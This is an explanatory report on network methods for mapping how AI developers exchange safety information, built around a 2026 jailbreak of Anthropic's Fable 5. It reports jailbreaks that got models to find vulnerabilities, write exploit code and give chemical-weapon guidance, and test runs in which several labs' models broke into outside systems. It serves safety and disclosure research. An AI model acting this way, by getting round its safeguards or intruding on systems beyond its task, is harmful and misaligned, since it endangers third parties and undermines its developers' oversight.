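# Core-periphery structure and hubs in the collaboration networks of AI developers, and who receives safety information

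## What ties connect AI developers, and what counts as safety information?

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete, but they also write papers together, sit in the same industry bodies, rent computing power from one another, hire each other's staff and send their models to the same outside testers. Social scientists describe such arrangements as a network. Its nodes are organisations or people, and a tie is a recorded relation between two of them, such as a joint paper or a testing contract. Often a few organisations hold a large share of the ties, and a densely connected group at the centre may deal mostly with its own members. This matters for safety because people can act on a warning about a flaw only if they receive it.

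On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the prompts led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive also spoke with US officials (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*).

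The account of what followed comes mostly from unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon called the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. That evening an export control order barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

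Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in this result because it wanted the order lifted. If the result is right, the finding also concerned OpenAI and Moonshot, whose models could do the work without a jailbreak. Those known to have heard of the finding early are Anthropic, the US government and Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says whether OpenAI or Moonshot received the report. Axios also doesn't name the five other companies or explain how they had something to tell officials by Thursday night.

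### The vocabulary of networks

Ties can have a direction. Amazon's finding went to the government, and Anthropic says it received very little from the government. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* leaves open whether Amazon started this chain by testing Fable on its own initiative or whether the White House had asked it to, as a source told Politico. Ties can also have a weight, such as the number of joint papers, the sum invested or the hours spent on testing. A node's degree is the number of its ties. Where ties have a direction, in-degree counts the ties a node receives and out-degree counts the ties it sends.

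A network has a core-periphery structure when some nodes (the core) have dense ties with one another and the rest (the periphery) have few ties, mostly to the core. A hub is a node with far more ties than most others, and it need not belong to a core. For example, a testing firm with thirty clients that never deal with each other is a hub in a network with no core.

A broker lies on many of the paths between groups that are otherwise poorly connected. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws to the companies they affect, acted as a broker in 2025, when two people reported jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' chatbots. The Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records that the Center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta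 on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. X therefore had 17 days' warning, compared with OpenAI's 50. Although the timing differed, all seven competitors received the warning without needing ties to one another.

Two more terms describe how networks form. Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to have ties more often than chance would produce given their numbers, as when companies write papers with other companies more often than the field's mix of institutions would predict. Preferential attachment is growth in which a node's chance of gaining a new tie rises with the number it already has. For example, a testing firm may win its fourth large client because it can point to the first three.

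### What each kind of tie is likely to carry

Joint papers are the easiest ties to count because authors list their affiliations, but they are a weak guide to how safety information flows. Co-authors learn each other's results well before publication, but only on the paper's subject, and a company has good reason to keep an unfixed vulnerability out of a draft that outsiders will read. Counting joint papers also exaggerates how connected organisations are, since one paper with authors from ten organisations adds 45 ties, one for each pair.

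Shared membership has the same problem. An affiliation network links organisations to the bodies they belong to, and analysts infer ties between the members. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, yields 15 such ties, which all look the same in the network whatever any two members exchange. Safety information has a fair chance of passing between these members, because the FMF exists partly for that purpose and they signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange it. Seats on the same trade association would yield identical ties, with much less reason to expect members to exchange safety information.

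Investment and cloud contracts provide money, computing power and access to models. Buying shares in a developer does not oblige the buyer to tell it about jailbreaks, or to keep quiet about them. But a company that resells a model has reason to test it and has staff who can. An Amazon spokesperson told the press that governments seek the company's advice on security risks because it is a leading cloud provider. These contracts also connect competitors. Customers can reach Anthropic's models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three belong to the FMF alongside Anthropic. When two companies have several ties, a count that merges them hides which one the information passed through.

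Testing contracts are the ties most likely to carry safety information, since the developer gives the tester access to a model and pays for findings about its safety. Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), several private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. What a tester learns from one client may also matter to another. The security firm Irregular tested models for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and in May 2026 models from all four broke into outside systems during its tests. OpenAI attributed its own incidents to a misconfigured environment, which had live internet access although the models' instructions described a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in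 late July, and that the four then disclosed separately over seven weeks, Google last. Irregular did not confirm that the breaches at all four were one issue until after Google's disclosure. For most of that time, the public saw what looked like unrelated failures of different companies' models, although they all involved the same supplier.

Staff moves are harder to judge because a career record shows that someone changed jobs but not what information they took with them. A researcher who changes employers knows from years of experience which tests mislead and which safeguards fail. Confidentiality agreements forbid sharing documents and specific details, but they can hardly stop someone from using that experience to avoid repeating a mistake. General know-how probably spreads this way, while knowledge of specific vulnerabilities mostly does not, or is out of date by the time the new job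 starts.

A legal reporting duty creates a one-way tie from a company to an authority. For example, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents. Such a duty makes it likely that the authority will learn of an incident that meets the reporting threshold, but the authority won't necessarily tell anyone else.

Sharing safety information sometimes creates a new tie. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company reports vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software to the vendors and volunteer maintainers responsible for it, who may never have dealt with OpenAI before. A map of contracts and memberships would not show these contacts.

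### Kinds of safety information

Safety information is knowledge that helps others prevent or limit harm from AI. A developer may share different parts of it through different channels. For Anthropic, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists notifying the government when a model needs stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 standard, publishing reports on misuse in March and August 2025, and exchanging information with other firms through the Frontier Model Forum. The table lists the main kinds of safety information, with a rough judgement of who can use each and what could go wrong if everyone had it.

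| Kind | Example | Who can act on it | Danger of wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A jailbreak that works on several models | Developers of the affected models | High until they have a fix |
| Threats | Signs that a group is trying to steal a model | Security teams, cloud providers, police | Moderate: it warns the group |
| Dangerous capabilities | A model can help with a chemical weapon | Governments, developers of similar models | Low for the bare fact, high for the working details |
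| Evaluation results | How often a model failed a safety test | Regulators, customers, other testers | Low, unless the prompts come with the scores |
| Safeguards | A filter that blocks a class of attacks | Any developer, small ones above all | Usually low, though details can expose gaps |
| Incidents | A model broke into a real company's system | Victims, authorities, developers with a similar set-up | Usually low for the public, high for the company's reputation |

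It matters a great deal whether information helps attackers before it helps defenders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because bad actors could use it to extract dangerous material before the developer patches the model. After the patch, the jailbreak is much less useful to them. The worst cases are universal jailbreaks, which get past safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of these in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques.

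Jailbreaks also differ in severity. Anthropic has proposed scoring them on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many distinct offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that scores low on all four does little harm if it becomes public, and Anthropic places those reported for Fable by the end of June near the bottom of the scale.

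Developers have a conflict of interest over the information in the last row of the table. A developer that keeps an incident or a jailbreak quiet may be protecting the public or itself, and outsiders have difficulty telling which. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that acknowledging a successful jailbreak damages a developer's reputation, and that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

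### Sharing, reporting and response

People use the terms "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" loosely, but the differences between them affect who receives safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief dated 12 May, defines all three. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It needs no triggering event, goes in several directions, and serves collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It goes one way, from the company to the authority, and usually rests on a legal duty or an agreement, though a company can also report voluntarily. Incident response is the operational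 work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering. The affected developer's own teams lead it in real time, with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies where needed.

The Frontier Model Forum wants the three kept apart mainly because firms will tell a sharing group less if joining it can trigger a duty to report. Sharing about near misses would fall most, since they often sit below the threshold for a formal report and voluntary exchange is the natural place for them. The brief also warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to act on the reports. This advice seems right, although industry funds the Forum, and its members have an obvious interest in keeping voluntary exchange at some distance from regulators. Two days after the brief, in slides with the same title for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop,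 the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

Amazon's call to Washington doesn't fit any one category well. It resembles reporting because it went one way, to government, after a specific finding, but no account of it mentions a legal duty, and the product was another company's. Anthropic then responded by training a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Its work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks counts as sharing. Its promise to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks amounts to voluntary reporting, since Anthropic decides which ones are significant.

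### Connected, entitled, informed

Two organisations may have a tie that gives neither a right to information, and an organisation that has such a right may still receive nothing. Outsiders can often find out who is connected from papers, membership lists and contracts.

The contract, agreement or law behind a tie determines who is entitled to receive information, and may also determine who can pass it on. These terms can differ sharply between ties that would look the same on a network diagram. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, a researcher who joins Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons signs a non-disclosure agreement, and needs express consent to reveal even a resolved jailbreak outside the programme. A researcher who uses Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable signs no such agreement and may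 also report the jailbreak to other affected developers.

It is hardest to establish who received the information, because that requires dated evidence from both sender and recipient. The CERT Coordination Center gives the dates it sent its notices, which is more than most sources offer. But only DeepSeek, of the seven companies, has a statement on record, and the note names Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services without listing any notice to Microsoft. Even a message that arrives may not be passed on. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) gives for such reports, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

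The evidence on what developers share with each other is more limited. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that member firms have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. This is the industry's own account, and it covers the members as a group, so it doesn't show whether or when any one firm received a particular warning.

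## How can one tell whether a network has a core, a periphery and hubs?

Network researchers have proposed many methods for determining from records of ties whether a network has a core. These methods use different definitions of a core, so the same set of ties can have a core according to one method but not another.

A small invented network of eight organisations, A to H, helps to compare them. A, B and C all have ties to one another. D and E each have a single tie, to A. F and G each have one to B, and H has one to C. That makes eight ties out of a possible 28. A and B have degree 4, C has degree 3 and the other five have degree 1. Most people who drew this network would call A, B and C the core.

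### An ideal core and the best split

Borgatti and Everett (2000) proposed a formal definition of core-periphery structure in *Models of core/periphery structures*, after sociologists and economists had written about cores and peripheries for decades without one. They started from a star, in which one central node has a tie to every other node and the others have none among themselves. Their ideal pattern replaces the central node with a core of several nodes. All core nodes have ties to one another and to every peripheral node, while peripheral nodes have no ties among themselves.

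Real networks only approximate this pattern, and the method measures how closely. For any split of the nodes into core and periphery, it makes two lists with one entry per pair of nodes. The first records whether the ideal pattern has a tie between them (1 or 0), and the second records whether the data do. The fit is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. A computer tries many splits and keeps the one with the highest fit. Since every entry is 1 or 0, the correlation depends only on four counts: p pairs, t observed ties, s ties in the ideal pattern, and m ties that appear in both.

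r = (pm − ts) / √(t(p − t) × s(p − s))

With A, B and C as the core, the ideal pattern has 18 ties: three inside the core and 15 between core and periphery. All eight observed ties are among them, so the fit is (28 × 8 − 8 × 18) / √(8 × 20 × 18 × 10), or about 0.47. The fit is this low because the network lacks the other ten ties. D, for example, would need ties to B and C as well as to A.

Borgatti and Everett recommend a looser version that ignores pairs with one member in the core and one in the periphery. That leaves 13 pairs. All three core pairs have ties and none of the ten peripheral pairs do, so the fit is exactly 1.0, whereas the same eight ties have only a mediocre fit under the stricter version.

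The two versions also produce different cores. Under the strict ideal, the best split has only A and B in the core, with a fit of 0.52. A core of A, B and H fits exactly as well as one of A, B and C, at 0.47, even though H has no tie to A or B. This is because the strict ideal treats ties inside the core and ties to the periphery alike, and all eight ties touch A, B or H. The choice of ideal can matter as much with real data. For citations among social work journals in 1985–86, Borgatti and Everett found a best fit of 0.54 with the strict ideal and 0.86 with the looser one. A reported fit therefore means little unless its author says which ideal was used.

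For AI developers the looser version makes more sense, since nobody expects every small firm to deal with every large one. But it ignores ties between the core and the periphery. If D, E, F, G and H lost their only ties, the fit would still be 1.0, although no warning from the core could then reach them. Anyone using this version should therefore also report the share of core-periphery pairs that have a tie, which is 5 out of 15 in the example.

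The direction of ties can also change the result. One of the journals cited most of the core journals, but only one journal cited it, and it dropped out of the core when Borgatti and Everett took direction into account. An organisation that sends reports to many others but hears back from only one would drop out in the same way.

A high fit also needs a test against chance. Borgatti and Everett tested a guess that the males in a troop of monkeys formed the core of its interactions. The fit was 0.206, but randomly shuffled labels fit at least as well more than a tenth of the time, so they rejected the guess. If someone named A, B and C as the core in advance, the fit would be 1.0, and the probability that a randomly chosen trio would fit that well is about 0.018, because only one of the 56 possible trios does. This calculation is worthless if a computer searched for the trio, because a search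 finds the best-fitting trio even when the ties are random. Anyone who suspects that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum form a core in joint research should name them before looking at the papers.

Borgatti and Everett also describe a version without a sharp boundary between core and periphery. Each node gets a coreness value, and the expected strength of a tie is the product of the two nodes' values. Under some simplifying assumptions, these values are the principal eigenvector of the table of ties, so a node's coreness depends on its neighbours' coreness. In the example, with values scaled so that A and B have 1.00, C has 0.88, D, E, F and G have 0.38, and H has 0.33. H has the lowest value because its only partner is C.

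### Hubs, brokers and dense groups

A hub needs no such model, since anyone can count ties. To describe how unequal a whole network is, the sociologist Linton Freeman compared each node's degree dᵢ with the largest degree D and divided by the highest total that n nodes could produce:

degree centralisation = Σ(D − dᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

The result is 1 for a star and 0 when all nodes have the same degree. In the example, the differences from 4 are 0, 0, 1 and five 3s, so centralisation is 16/42, about 0.38. Centralisation measures how far ties concentrate on the best-connected node, but not whether the well-connected nodes are tied to each other.

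The k-core does address that. It is the largest set of nodes in which every member has at least k ties to other members. One finds the 2-core by removing every node with fewer than two ties, recounting, and repeating until no more nodes drop out. D, E, F, G and H drop out in the first round. A, B and C keep two ties each and form the 2-core. No 3-core exists, because none of them has three ties within the group. The procedure involves no ideal pattern and no search, so everyone gets the same answer. However, a k-core need not be central. Twenty firms in a ring, each dealing only with its two neighbours, form a 2-core with no centre. Data on joint papers can mislead even more, since a single paper by ten organisations creates a 9-core.

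Betweenness finds brokers. For a node v, take each pair of other nodes s and t and work out what share of the shortest paths between them runs through v:

betweenness(v) = Σ (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

In the example, A and B each lie between 11 of the 21 pairs of other nodes, C lies between 6, and the remaining five lie between none. Betweenness assumes that information takes the shortest route and that every intermediary passes it on. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement may have high betweenness in a network of contracts but pass on no information.

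Zhou and Mondragón proposed the rich-club coefficient after finding that the Internet's hubs had dense ties among themselves. If N nodes have more than k ties each, and E ties run among those nodes, then:

φ(k) = 2E / (N(N − 1))

Three nodes in the example, A, B and C, have more than one tie, and all three possible ties among them exist, so φ(1) = 1. If A, B and C had dealt only with their own partners, the coefficient would have been 0. They would still have been hubs, but of three separate clusters. Borgatti and Everett call such a set of central nodes an empty core.

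φ(k) can be high even when hubs have no particular tendency to connect to each other, because nodes with many ties will often be linked by chance. *Structure and dynamics of core/periphery networks* (Csermely, London and colleagues, 2013) reports that the coefficient rises with degree even in random networks. The usual correction is to divide φ(k) by its average in randomised networks in which every node keeps its degree. One way to make these networks is to pick two ties, such as A–D and B–F, swap their ends to get A–F and B–D, and repeat many times. A ratio above 1 means that hubs have more ties to each other than expected from their degrees.

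### Unequal degrees can look like a core

The same randomised networks pose a problem for Borgatti and Everett's approach. Kojaku and Masuda (2017), in *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network*, showed that a network divided into a single core and a single periphery can never have both a denser core and a sparser periphery than a null model that preserves degrees.

The proof counts the two ends of each tie. Randomisation changes which ends meet, but the core and the periphery each keep the same total number of ends. If the core has more internal ties than expected, it has fewer ends left for ties to the periphery. Because there are only two groups, more of the periphery's ends must then meet each other. The periphery therefore also has more internal ties than expected, by exactly the same number.

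Kojaku and Masuda applied this to a karate club of 34 members, a standard test case in which earlier researchers had found a core. Borgatti and Everett's method finds a plausible core, but it has only 5 internal ties, while the members' degrees alone would predict about 13. The periphery has 19 internal ties, against a predicted 27 or so, and there are 54 ties between the two groups, against about 38. Compared with chance, the club looks more like two groups whose members favor ties to the other group.

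In the eight-node example, A, B and C have a combined degree of 11, so the expected number of ties within the group is 11²/32, or about 3.8, against 3 observed. However, Kojaku and Masuda's null model lets a node have a tie to itself or several to the same partner. They allow this for convenience, and it hardly matters in a large network. Here, about 1.3 of the 3.8 expected ties would connect an organisation to itself. Without those, the expectation is 2.5, and the core looks slightly denser than chance. If one bars both self-ties and double ties, A, B and C are all tied to one another in every possible rewiring, because the five single-tie nodes can take only five of their 11 tie ends. The expectation is then exactly 3, and the corrected rich-club ratio is exactly 1.

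A core can exceed the degree-based expectation if the network also has ties outside the core and its periphery. *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks* (2024) gives the condition for a core-periphery pair with no ties to the rest of the network and none within its periphery. Twice the number of ties inside the core, multiplied by twice the number of ties in the rest of the network, must exceed the square of the number of core-periphery ties. In the example, the rest of the network needs at least three ties. Suppose three more organisations, I, J and K, are all tied to one another and to no one else. The expected number of ties among A, B and C falls from 3.8 to 2.75, so the three observed ties now exceed it, even though A, B and C have the same ties as before. Including a few more companies could therefore change whether a study of AI developers finds a core.

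How much the objection matters depends on the question. If A learns of a dangerous flaw, the actual ties determine whom it can tell, and it makes no difference to D whether those ties reflect a preference among large firms or only the firms' unequal numbers of partners. The null model matters when someone claims that the leading firms favour each other or form a club. The model doesn't explain why degrees are unequal, though preferential attachment is one possible explanation.

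*Statistical inference for core-periphery structures* (Yanchenko, Sengupta and Mukherjee, 2025) uses a definition that a single core can satisfy even after allowing for degrees. Ties must be densest inside the core, less dense between core and periphery, and least dense within the periphery. More ties must also touch the core than degrees predict, but ties inside the core need not be denser than degrees predict. The procedure first compares the network with one in which every pair is equally likely to have a tie, which is an easy test to pass, and then with a model that allows for unequal degrees. Among thirteen real networks, significant core-periphery structure was fairly rare, although researchers had often described it as common.

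### Layers, several cores and communities

*A Clarified Typology of Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Gallagher, Young and Foucault Welles, 2020) distinguishes the usual hub-and-spoke form, with one core and one periphery, from a layered form, with several nested layers. In the layered form, the likelihood of a tie between two nodes depends on the layer of the outer one. A firm in the outermost layer is therefore as likely to have a tie to another firm in that layer as to one in the innermost layer. This affects how a warning spreads, because a small firm in a hub-and-spoke network depends on the core for news, while one in a layered network may hear as easily from another small firm.

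Borgatti and Everett's method looks for the first form, and k-cores suggest the second. Across 142 networks, Gallagher and colleagues found that the two methods' groupings were typically about a third of the maximum possible distance apart. The groupings almost always differed widely on authorship networks, the type that joint papers by AI developers would form. To choose between the two forms, the researchers fitted a statistical model of each and compared how many bits each model needed to describe the network, including the bits needed to list who belongs to which group. Neither form gave the shorter description for every network.

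The choice of model made a large difference in a network of 74,214 people who shared or wrote posts with the hashtag #MeToo in its first 12 hours. The hub-and-spoke model described the network in 7.6 bits per tie, compared with 9.9 for the best layered model. The layered model also badly underestimated how much of the hashtag's reach came from people in the periphery, with an error of 63% at one cut-off.

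A network may also have several cores, each with its own periphery. Kojaku and Masuda wrote an algorithm that searches for such pairs while allowing for each node's degree. It compares each pair with those of the same size in 500 randomised networks, and leaves nodes outside any significant pair unclassified. In the network of a karate club that later split in a dispute, it found one pair around the president and another around the instructor. In a network of the characters in *Les Misérables*, Valjean and Javert have very many ties but belong to no significant pair. Someone looking only at degree could easily mistake such hubs for a core. Among AI developers, a search for a single core could merge two national groups that rarely collaborate with each other.

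Geremia, De Stefano and Fop (2025), in *Community-level core-periphery structures in collaboration networks*, apply the idea to whole communities. First, they divide the nodes into communities, either with an algorithm or by a known attribute such as region. Next, they calculate the density of ties between each pair of communities, which is the number of ties divided by the number of possible ones. Finally, they search for the division into core and peripheral communities that maximises

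(δ + μ − σ for the core) − (δ + μ + σ for the periphery)

Here δ is the share of community pairs with any tie between them, μ is the average density of the pairs with ties, and σ is how much those densities vary. The best core consists of communities that nearly all deal with one another, often and to a similar extent.

The community method was tried on joint papers by 2,691 Italian academics in statistics, business and sociology. Borgatti and Everett's older method had only sorted these academics by their number of co-authors. All 257 core members had between 7 and 30, and everyone else had 6 or fewer. The community method found six core communities and three peripheral ones. One peripheral community consisted of specialists in an advanced branch of statistical theory who published in leading journals but had few ties to other communities. Of the people in core communities, 69% had too few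 co-authors to count as core under the older method.

For AI, the communities could be companies, universities, government institutes and outside testers. The result would then show which kinds of organisation deal with one another, though it could hide large differences within each kind. A small laboratory, for example, might not receive a warning even if laboratories as a group belong to the core. The result also depends entirely on how the network is first divided into communities, and the method needs at least two communities on each side, or four in all. Grouping the example as A with D and E, B with F and G, and C with H gives only three, so the method can't be used on it.

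### Ten to twenty firms, with some ties out of sight

Most of these methods were developed on networks with hundreds or thousands of nodes. A network of leading AI developers might plausibly include only ten to twenty companies, and several of the statistical tests stop working at that size. The test by Yanchenko and colleagues applies only if the size of the core multiplied by the network's density exceeds 1. In the eight-node example that product is about 0.75, so the test doesn't apply. It does apply to a network of twenty firms with 57 of the 190 possible ties and a suspected core of five, but there the formula requires the density inside the core to exceed the density between core and periphery by about 1.08. Even a perfect core would fail, because no density can exceed 1.

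Randomising the ties while fixing each node's degree can be just as uninformative. If self-ties and double ties are barred, the ties in the example can be arranged in only 30 ways. All 30 have the same shape and differ only in how the five single-tie nodes are distributed among A, B and C, so no measure of the network's shape could differ from chance. Csermely and colleagues warn that a null model with too many constraints loses its power, and in a very small network, fixing the degrees may be enough to cause this. Failing to find a significant core among fifteen firms is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

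Missing ties add to the difficulty. The table shows how the example changes if an observer doesn't know about the tie between B and C, or if D and F turn out to have a tie that nobody recorded.

| Measure | Eight ties as given | B–C hidden | D–F added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of core A, B, C, ignoring core-periphery pairs | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Fit of core A, B, C, requiring all core-periphery ties | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
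| Degree centralisation | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Members of the 2-core | A, B, C | None | A, B, C, D, F |
| Betweenness of A, B and C | 11, 11, 6 | 17, 11, 6 | 9, 9, 6 |
| Rich-club coefficient, nodes with more than one tie | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The 2-core changes most, vanishing in one case and growing to five members in the other. But adding a missing tie to the record can never remove a node from a k-core, so if every recorded tie is real, every node in the recorded k-core also belongs to the true one. Betweenness can be too high or too low when ties are missing. With B–C hidden, A appears to be the network's main broker, although B and C can reach each other without it. Missing ties can also raise or lower centralisation.

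Secret ties are a worse problem than ties missing by accident, because they follow a pattern. If large developers sign confidential agreements mostly with one another, the core will look less connected in the public record than it is. If journalists and regulators look more closely at large companies, small firms' ties will be missing more often, and the periphery will look less connected than it is. A testing firm that never names its clients may not appear at all, even if it is the only link between several competitors. More data of the same kind won't correct these errors. It is more useful to list the ties that could plausibly exist, recalculate each measure with and without them, and report the whole range of results.

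## Do AI developers and safety researchers work mostly with others like themselves?

Measures of cores and hubs treat all nodes as interchangeable, but researchers and companies differ. If they deal mostly with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily, that affects who hears a warning. In *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) conclude from decades of research that the less alike two people are, the more intermediaries information usually has to pass through to get from one to the other.

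### Opportunity, choice and influence

People can work mostly with others like themselves without preferring to. If nine in ten AI researchers in a city work on safety, a safety researcher there who picks colleagues at random will mostly have colleagues in safety. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and they call any excess over it inbreeding homophily. They warn against reading the excess as choice, since part of it comes from smaller settings within the population, such as workplaces and clubs, and part from traits that go together. Two developers with the same view of AI risk may also share a city, an investor and former colleagues, and any of these could have brought them together.

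Shared settings strongly affect who forms ties with whom. In one study that the review covers, ties that began in places such as workplaces and voluntary organisations were twice as homogeneous as expected by chance. In another, serving on the same committee was the best predictor of which members of the US Congress sponsored bills together, after allowing for many characteristics of the members and their districts.

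Partners can also become more alike after they meet. Studies that followed teenagers over time found that friends were similar in school achievement and marijuana use mainly because they had chosen friends like themselves, and less because they influenced each other. Companies might behave differently. Two developers with nearly identical safety policies may have started working together because they already agreed, or one may have copied the other later. Determining which happened requires dated records of both the collaboration and the policies.

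Ties between unlike partners also tend to end sooner. Over four years in one investment bank, bankers' dealings with each other lasted much longer than their dealings with people in other roles. A network recorded on a single date therefore looks more homophilous than the ties people originally formed. Homophily may also increase in turbulent times. McPherson and colleagues cite a study of community organisations in which cooperation at such times was most likely between organisations whose people had similar educational backgrounds. If AI companies behave the same way, a developer would send an urgent warning first to its most similar partners.

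### What a share of 80% can mean

The simplest measure of homophily is the share of ties that join nodes of the same type. It can mislead badly, because the share to expect by chance depends on how many ties each type has. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, corrects for this with an assortativity coefficient:

r = (observed same-type share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Squaring each type's share of all tie ends and adding up the squares gives the expected share. The coefficient is 1 if every tie joins nodes of the same type and 0 if types mix at random.

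When 80% of ties are same-type, two groups may be strongly separated or as mixed as possible, depending on how tie ends are divided between them. If each group holds half of the tie ends, the expected same-type share is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and r is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the groups hold 90% and 10%, the expected share is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and r is −0.02/0.18, or about −0.11. In that second case, 80% is the lowest share possible, and it occurs only when the small group's members have no ties to each other.

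For comparison, Newman finds an r of 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, and 0.59 for US college football teams, which mostly play others in their own regional conference. He also estimates the error in r by leaving out one tie at a time and recalculating. In a network with 20 ties, 8 within each of two groups and 4 between them, r is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.19. Any coefficient for a dozen or so AI developers will be about as imprecise.

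### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

There is a detailed measurement of how much AI researchers work with others like themselves, but not one for the companies that employ them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often people who study AI safety write papers with people who study AI ethics. They use "safety" to mean work on keeping capable systems under control, including robustness, deception by models and catastrophic risk, and "ethics" to mean work on harms such as bias, discrimination and surveillance.

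The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including general machine-learning and language-processing conferences and three devoted to ethics or security. A search for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords narrowed these to 11,831 papers. A language model then removed papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Authors are labelled the same way, based on all their papers together. The network includes only the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690, who had at least two papers.

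In this network, 83.1% of ties join authors in the same field. Of the ties that involve a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. These percentages imply that safety authors hold about 55% of the tie ends and that r is about 0.66, slightly above the figure for race in San Francisco.

The treatment of mixed authors makes this result hard to interpret. They make up 51% of authors in the network but only about 9% of authors with a single paper, because each further paper is another chance to use a word from the other field's list. Some words also identify a field poorly, such as "AI transparency", which counts towards safety, while "transparency" counts towards ethics. The three percentages are almost exactly consistent with every author belonging to one of two groups. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have assigned mixed authors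 to one side or the other, although they describe same-field ties as linking people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

A more serious problem is that the authors' labels come from the same papers that create the ties. Someone who has written only safety papers can never share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because a joint paper would count towards both authors' labels. If every author wrote two papers with different co-authors, a coin toss decided each paper's field, and authors with one paper in each field were labelled at random, 62.5% of ties would join authors with the same label. The value of r would be 0.25, even though nobody chose co-authors by field.

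The study's two null models don't correct for this. One shuffles the labels among the authors, and the other rewires the ties while preserving degrees. Both break the connection between labels and papers, so the coin-toss example would also show significant homophily when compared with either model. The models also don't account for authors who share an employer, a city or a conference. Two ethics conferences supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, and people who attend them will meet others in ethics.

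Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers have a tie if they share an author. This avoids the circularity, and only 9.5% of the papers are mixed. In this network, 71.2% of ties join papers in the same field, and r is about 0.40. But it shows whether researchers stay in one field from paper to paper, not whom they work with.

### How much depends on a few authors

Removing the 100 authors with the most ties raises the share of ties within the same field from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing the top 400 raises it to 90.7%. The best-connected authors therefore collaborate across the fields more often than others do.

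The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the detailed results give this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most ties, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The table compares this share with the two null models, before and after removing the best-connected authors.

| Authors removed | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
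|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

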